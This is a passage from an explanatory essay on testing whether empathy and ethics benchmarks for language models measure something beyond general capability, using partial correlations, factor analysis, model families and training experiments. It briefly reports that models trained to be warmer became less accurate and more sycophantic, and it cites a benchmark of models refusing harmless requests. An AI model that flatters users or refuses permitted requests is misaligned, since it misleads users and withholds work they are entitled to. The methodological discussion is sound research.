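If the benchmarks had instead correlated at 0.90 with each other, the numerator would be 0.135 and the result about 0.59. Models that scored higher on one empathy benchmark than their capability predicted would usually exceed the prediction on the other too. Although the raw correlations of 0.80 and 0.90 are close, only the higher one is good evidence that the benchmarks share something besides capability.

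Drops this large also occur in real data. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) describes six measures of how well models reason. Two of them correlated at 0.874, but at only 0.153 after the researchers controlled for a third. The correlation between another pair fell from 0.566 to −0.029. The figures are imprecise because the 28 observations came from seven models, each tested on four datasets.

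A partial correlation can be too high if the measure of capability is unreliable, because controlling for that measure then removes only part of the effect of capability. In the invented example, if the measure had a reliability of 0.90, correcting for its unreliability would lower the partial correlation from 0.59 to about 0.36. The remaining correlation could also come from method variance, so the builder should compare benchmarks that are scored in different ways.

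Controlling for capability can also remove part of the construct. A model has to read well to understand what a distressed person has written, so reading comprehension is arguably part of cognitive empathy. One or both benchmarks may therefore measure empathy even if their partial correlation is near zero, but anyone who already has the capability scores would learn little about empathy from the benchmarks.

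### Zhu's two tests

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether a whole group of benchmarks measures something separate. The group consisted of four economic benchmarks, which simulate paid work such as professional assignments and banking procedures. Zhu compared them with eight others on academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

The data were scores for 421 configurations from a public leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is one model at one setting, so a model that can reason for a short or a long time may appear more than once. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance.

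#### Adjusting for release date

Newer models tend to do better at everything, so two benchmarks may correlate only because both sets of scores have risen over time. In Zhu's analysis, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. With three factors extracted, this adjustment reduced the largest factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent.

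This drop of 14.9 percentage points fell just short of the 15 Zhu had set as a threshold, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −5.3 to 32.7. Even a precise estimate would need careful interpretation, because newer models are better partly due to improved training, and the adjustment removes that real progress along with any coincidence of timing.

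#### The structural test

Zhu next used parallel analysis to test whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. This method keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than one from a same-sized table of random numbers usually would. Before the date adjustment, the main factor explained as much variance as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.79. The next factor reached 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed after the adjustment as well, so by the rule fixed in advance there was no separate economic factor.

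When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one. A test of difficult coding (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also loaded on it, so "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor.

#### The predictive test

Parallel analysis can miss a small factor, especially in a sample of 96. Zhu therefore also tested whether several factors predict economic scores better than a single overall score does:

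1. Hide one economic benchmark.
2. Summarize the other 11 either as a single average or as three factor scores.
3. Using some of the configurations, find the formula that best predicts the hidden benchmark from each summary.
4. Compare the errors on the configurations left out of step 3.

With linear formulas, which add up weighted scores, the single average explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden benchmarks and the three factors explained 81 percent. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance (the squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055). With methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, the single average did better on all four benchmarks. The linear result deserves more weight because the trees were less accurate overall and 96 cases are few for such flexible methods, but the conclusion still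 depends on the choice of method.

Zhu concludes that a structural and a predictive test can lead to opposite conclusions, and that a builder should report both. However, the predictive result is weak evidence about the economic benchmarks in particular, because three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than an average did, by a slightly larger margin (0.048). The leaderboard as a whole therefore seems to have more than one dimension, but nothing shows that one of them is economic. When an economic benchmark was hidden, the 11 benchmarks used to predict it also included the other three economic ones, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

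For an empathy benchmark, a more useful test is whether general benchmarks predict its scores better when combined with another empathy benchmark than they do alone. In the earlier example, capability alone explains 81 percent of the variation in one empathy benchmark. Adding the other benchmark raises this to about 88 percent if the partial correlation is 0.59, but barely changes it if the partial correlation is 0.15. The builder should calculate these figures on models that were not used to fit the formula, because an extra predictor nearly always appears to help on the models that were.

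### The missing study of emotion and morality

No published study appears to have run both of Zhu's tests on a group of emotional or moral benchmarks. The closest is by Desai and colleagues, who found that two ethics benchmarks agreed more with capability tests than with each other. They did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks, but suggest doing so in future work. Two ethics benchmarks would also be too few to define a factor well.

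Their study provides a simple test that benchmark builders could borrow. It compares a benchmark's average absolute correlation with others of the same label to its average absolute correlation with a rival group. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, a difference of 0.15. A benchmark of how often models refuse harmless requests passed easily, since its correlations with benchmarks of the same kind were 0.52 to 0.62 higher than those with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks. An empathy benchmark should likewise correlate more strongly with other empathy benchmarks than with reading comprehension.

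Studies of emotional benchmarks have mostly compared emotional skills with one another. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found that the rankings of 11 models on recognizing emotions, classifying behavior and predicting preferences were largely independent. For example, models that were better at predicting which reply a user preferred tended to be worse at judging which behaviors that user wanted (correlation −0.36). The researchers interpret this as evidence that emotional intelligence consists of separable abilities.

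That may be right, but the correlations would also be low if the measures had little to do with the construct. The researchers included no general benchmark, so they couldn't test whether the skills have anything in common beyond capability. And with 11 models, an observed correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. Lv and colleagues used only nine models for FACET, and a factor analysis of so few would be close to meaningless.

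### Problems with treating models as people

People in a psychological study are usually separate cases, but language models come in families, and many are slightly altered copies of others. If a builder finds the partial correlation of 0.59 in a sample of 60 unrelated models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.73. If the 60 models are 12 families of five nearly identical versions, the sample contains little more information than 12 models would, and the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.88.

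Researchers have tried to account for related models in three ways. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but their results hardly changed when they kept 2,415 models instead of 591. Zhu repeated the predictive test with one configuration per model, which left 89, and found almost the same gain. Desai and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models. This is the best of the three approaches because it keeps the data and gives an interval that accounts for similarity within families. None of them fully solves the problem, since companies that share no models may still train on much of the same text.

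Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose the builder halves the spread in capability by dropping the weakest and strongest models. In the example with a partial correlation of 0.59, the correlation between the two empathy benchmarks falls from 0.90 to about 0.77, and their correlations with capability fall from 0.90 and 0.85 to about 0.72 and 0.63. The partial correlation remains 0.59 if empathy scores rise linearly with capability. It is therefore better than the raw correlation for comparing studies, unless the best models all score near the maximum.

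A partial correlation does not correct for changes in the kind of model tested. If the benchmark's builder adds ten companion chatbots that are warm but weak at everything else, a separate warmth factor may appear in the results. The correlations reflect the combinations of skills that developers have chosen to build, as well as any deeper connection between those skills.

Finally, a factor found across models need not describe how any one model works. Typists who type faster often make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes. Something similar may be true of warmth in language models. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer, the models became less accurate. Comparing different models would have suggested the opposite, because more capable models tend to get higher ratings as companions.

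### Changing one capacity at a time

Ibrahim and colleagues learned this by changing the models, which gives stronger evidence than comparing existing ones. Kearns also notes that correlations can't establish what causes a score, and suggests altering the parts of a model's network that researchers have linked to a capability.

A training experiment would be simpler. The builder starts with several copies of one model and trains each on something different, using the same amount of material. One copy practices working out what people feel and why, another practices mathematics, and a third learns to write warmly without learning anything new about emotions. All the copies then take tests that share no questions with the training material. If the benchmarks measure what their names suggest, the results should look something like these invented scores:

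| Version of the model | Emotion test with an answer key | Empathy as rated by recipients | Reading comprehension | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 55 | 70 | 65 |
| Trained on emotions | 72 | 64 | 71 | 65 |
| Trained on mathematics | 61 | 55 | 70 | 76 |
| Trained on warm style | 60 | 66 | 69 | 64 |

Training on emotions raises both empathy scores and leaves the others almost unchanged, while training on mathematics does the reverse. This would be good evidence that the emotion test measures something that can change separately from general capability. In the last row, recipients rate the copy trained on style even more highly than the copy trained on emotions, although it is no better at identifying what people feel. Without the copy trained on style, the builder could mistake better style for better understanding.

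The builder should repeat the experiment with several original models, because any one of them may respond to training in an unusual way. If the training material uses the same question format as the emotion test, the model may learn only the format, so the builder should check that scores also improve on a second emotion test with a different format. The builder should also test for side effects, because training seldom changes just one thing. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer models also became more sycophantic.

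A successful experiment would show that emotional skill *can* vary separately from capability, but the differences between two companies' chatbots already in use might still come almost entirely from capability. A builder therefore needs both the experiment and the correlations, because they answer different questions.

### A sequence of checks

A builder cannot use these statistics to determine what "empathy" should mean. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, propose that every social or moral benchmark come with a short four-part document. In it, the builder names the theory behind the benchmark and the capacity's components under that theory, identifies which of them the benchmark tests, describes the task and its scoring, and states what conclusions the scores can and cannot support.

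Their example is an empathy test in which a model reads about someone's situation and picks an emotion from a list. The theory they use divides empathy into sharing another person's feelings, distinguishing one's own feelings from theirs, taking their perspective, and regulating emotion. The test covers only perspective taking, so a high score doesn't justify calling the model empathetic. A second card, for a moral test, uses a theory that includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and records that the test covers only fairness.

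The researchers acknowledge that two people may complete the card differently for the same benchmark, and that an explicit theory can still be wrong. The card also makes expected correlations optional. A builder who wants to show that a benchmark is distinct should treat them as compulsory, because otherwise almost any result can be made to fit afterward. The full sequence for an empathy benchmark could then be:

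1. Complete the card and, as Freiesleben also recommends, write down which correlations should be high and which low before collecting any scores.
2. Choose the comparisons: at least two other empathy measures with different kinds of scoring, tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge, and measures of length and warmth.
3. Choose models from many families and with a wide range of capability, and calculate all uncertainty by family.
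4. Run the benchmark more than once, with some changes of wording. If the models' scores are too unstable or too similar to separate them, fix the benchmark before going on, because a low correlation with capability would mean nothing.
5. Correlate the scores with the other empathy measures, before and after removing capability. If little agreement remains, don't present the score as a separate capacity.
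6. Check that the benchmark agrees more with other empathy measures than with reading comprehension, length or warmth.
7. Test whether the other empathy measures improve predictions of the new scores beyond what the general benchmarks achieve, using families of models that played no part in fitting the formula.
8. Train copies of a model on different capacities and check that the right scores change.
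9. Test whether the scores predict something outside the benchmarks, such as whether people felt understood, among models of equal capability.

Much of this takes little extra work because Desai and colleagues have published the scores of all 53 of their models. The builder of a new benchmark could run it on some of those models and compare the results with scores from dozens of existing tests. Someone building an ethics benchmark could compare it right away with the two already in the collection. The builder of an empathy benchmark would first have to run other empathy tests on those models, because the collection has none.
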